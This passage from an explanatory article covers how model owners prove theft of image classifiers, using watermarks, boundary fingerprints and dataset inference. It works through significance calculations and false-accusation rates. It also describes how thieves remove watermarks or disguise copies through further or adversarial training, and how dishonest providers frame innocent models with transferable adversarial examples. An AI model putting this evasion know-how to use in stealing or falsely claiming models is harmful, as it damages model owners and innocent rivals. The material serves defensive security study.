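A later attack was much more effective. *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows that further training can lower the success rates of existing watermarks by at least 88.79%. For an entangled watermark on CIFAR-10, the success rate fell by 91.25% and accuracy by only 0.54%. The paper also proposes a watermark that is harder to remove, for which the provider adds an extra class of varied, unrelated images. After the same further training, this watermark kept a success rate of at least 70.15% in copies. A thief who knew about this design might find a better way to remove it.

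### From matching labels to a claim

Suppose a provider has 100 watermark pictures, all with the planted label "truck", and the suspect model has ten classes. Suppose also that an innocent model would call each picture a truck with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The probability that it matches at least $k$ of the labels is then

$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{100}\binom{100}{i}\,0.1^{\,i}\,0.9^{\,100-i}.$$

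The significance level is the highest probability of a false accusation that the judge will accept. The judge finds the smallest $k$ for which $P(X\ge k)$ is at most that level. The last column shows how often the judge would recognize a copy that gives the planted label 20% of the time.

| Significance level | Matches needed | Real copies recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 87% |
| 1% | 19 | 64% |
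| 0.1% | 21 | 44% |

If the suspect matches 20 labels, the provider can claim copying at the 1% level but not at the 0.1% level, because an innocent model would match at least that many 0.2% of the time. More watermark pictures would help. With 500, the 0.1% level requires about 72 matches, and a copy with a 20% match rate would reach that more than 99% of the time.

A result of 0.2% is not the probability that the suspect's owner is innocent. A provider who tested 100 innocent models at the 5% level would expect to accuse about four of them. The calculation also depends on the assumed match rate of 10%. Jia and colleagues warn that a horizontal line near the top of a "1" can make it look like a "7". If the planted label were "7", innocent models would match it far more often than chance. A judge should therefore measure the match rate on independently trained models.

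### Fingerprints near the boundary

A fingerprint requires no change to the target, so it doesn't reduce the target's accuracy. Two networks trained independently usually agree on clear pictures of cats and trucks but place their boundaries differently. A copy that inherits the target's boundary should therefore agree with the target on more inputs near that boundary than an independent model does.

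Copies also make mistakes near the boundary, so the provider has to choose the inputs carefully. In one method, which Liu and colleagues attribute to Lukas, the provider trains several copies of the target and several independent models. The provider then alters images until the target and its copies give a chosen wrong label and the independent models don't.

*CITED* (Shen, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for copied graph classifiers, which label items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. The provider first picks the items about which the target is least certain. The printed formula for this includes both entropy and the gap between the top two scores, but the gap term always equals zero, so the formula ranks items by entropy alone. The provider then adds items that have similar internal features and probabilities, or whose neighbors have different labels. The match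 rate is the share of all these items that the suspect and the target label the same way.

Following earlier work, Shen and colleagues assume that independently trained models have distinct decision boundaries, even with the same training data and architecture. For the method to work, these models must also differ from the target on the chosen items more than the copies do.

They tested this with 15 copies and 15 independent models on each of seven datasets. When the suspects returned only labels, a randomly chosen copy had a higher match rate than a randomly chosen independent model 76% to 99.9% of the time, counting ties as half. For three watermarking methods, the figure was between 16% and 71%, where 50% is chance.

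At 76%, the wrong model ranks higher in about a quarter of the comparisons, which is far too often to justify an accusation. Even if none of 15 independent models triggers a false claim, the true rate of false claims could be as high as 18%. The copies were also trained on the target's raw scores. A copy trained on labels alone may follow the target's boundary less closely and be harder to identify.

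### Testing for knowledge of the training data

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, start from the observation that training tends to move the decision boundary away from the training examples. A copy may inherit these wide margins, even if the thief never saw the examples. The label-only version of their test works as follows:

1. The provider takes a private training image and adds noise in one random direction, step by step, until the suspect's label changes. The distance covered is an estimate of the margin.
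2. The provider repeats this in 30 directions, and does the same for public images that the target never trained on.
3. A small model, which the provider has trained on distances measured on the target, turns each image's 30 distances into a score for how much it looks like training data.
4. A t-test compares the average scores of the private and public images. If the difference is significant, the provider claims the model.

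A single image reveals very little, but small differences add up over many images. Testing 100 images takes fewer than 30,000 queries, or up to 300 per image. At the earlier price of $1.20 per 1,000 queries, that would cost at most $36. The provider also has to reveal private training images to the suspect's owner, although fewer than 50 were enough for the 1% level in most tests.

The table gives approximate p-values from the label-only test with ten private images. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the suspect model were not a copy.

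| How the suspect model was made | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| From the target's labels for other photographs | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| From the target's probabilities for other photographs | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| From synthetic images, with access to the target itself | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Independently | 0.675 | 1 |

Ten images were enough to identify a copy trained only on the model's labels on CIFAR-10, but not on CIFAR-100. In both cases the attacker's 500,000 photographs were chosen for similarity to CIFAR-10, which may explain part of the difference.

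*On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) shows that a thief can also make a copy pass as independent in this test by training it on adversarial examples. This training changes the margins that the test measures, but it makes the copy somewhat less accurate.

### Copies made without real data

It isn't clear that data-free copies are harder to trace. In Maini and colleagues' test, the copy made from synthetic images left weaker evidence than the label-only copy on CIFAR-10, but stronger evidence on CIFAR-100. The attacker using synthetic images had the target model itself, so the result may not apply to a data-free attacker who sees only labels.

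Fingerprints might work better on some data-free copies. For example, Beetham and colleagues' data-free, label-only copy was unusually good for making adversarial examples, which suggests that it had learned well how the target behaves near the boundary.

Copies that learn mostly from a text-to-image generator, as Shi and colleagues' did, may be the hardest to trace because they are largely independent models. A few thousand labels from the target may leave little evidence in the copy, and the thief has also taken little from the target.

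### Innocent models and dishonest providers

An honest rival who trains on similar data may produce a model with similar margins, which the test can then mark as stolen. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* reports such false positives. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the highest-scoring independent model reached 90.0 on their scale for the strength of the evidence, while the lowest-scoring copy reached 72.8, so no threshold could separate all the copies from all the independent models. The test also can't distinguish theft from lawful training on the same public dataset.

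A dishonest provider can even claim that a model trained after the evidence was prepared is a copy. In an attack by Liu and colleagues, the provider registers adversarial examples as the test inputs. These examples often transfer between models, so models trained later and independently give the registered labels too. A dated record doesn't prevent this because the provider makes it before the accused model is trained.

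The table shows CIFAR-10 results for an innocent model whose architecture and training images differed from the accuser's. The strict threshold is the lowest match rate among real copies. The middle threshold is halfway between the strict threshold and the highest match rate among independent models.

| Method | Middle threshold | Strict threshold | Innocent model's match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
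| Unrelated images with wrong labels | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| Entangled watermark | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| DAWN | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| Lukas's fingerprint | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% |

All four false claims passed the middle threshold, and only DAWN's failed the strict one. False claims against Amazon's face-analysis service also passed the middle threshold, with a match rate of about 68%. *FIT-Print* (2025) finds that false claims succeed against three fingerprinting methods, and proposes fingerprints with a specified target output as a remedy.

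Raising the threshold would make the test miss stolen models. Liu and colleagues' copies had unusually high match rates because they started from the target's own weights, which a label-only thief doesn't have. Jia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 copies gave the planted label only about 19 percentage points more often than unmarked models did, so many of them would probably fall below even the middle threshold of 32.9%.

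A better safeguard is for the judge to train several independent models and reject the claim if they also match. The accuser could query the judge's models to try to design inputs that avoid this check, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of claims or charging for them. The judge could also choose the watermark inputs before the provider releases the target. That doesn't work for DAWN, whose test inputs come from customers, or for dataset inference, where a dishonest provider can manipulate the training data.

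The owner of an innocent model can reduce the risk by training it on adversarial examples. In Liu and colleagues' test, this lowered the match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, which was still above the 29.0% threshold for the simplest watermark. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%.
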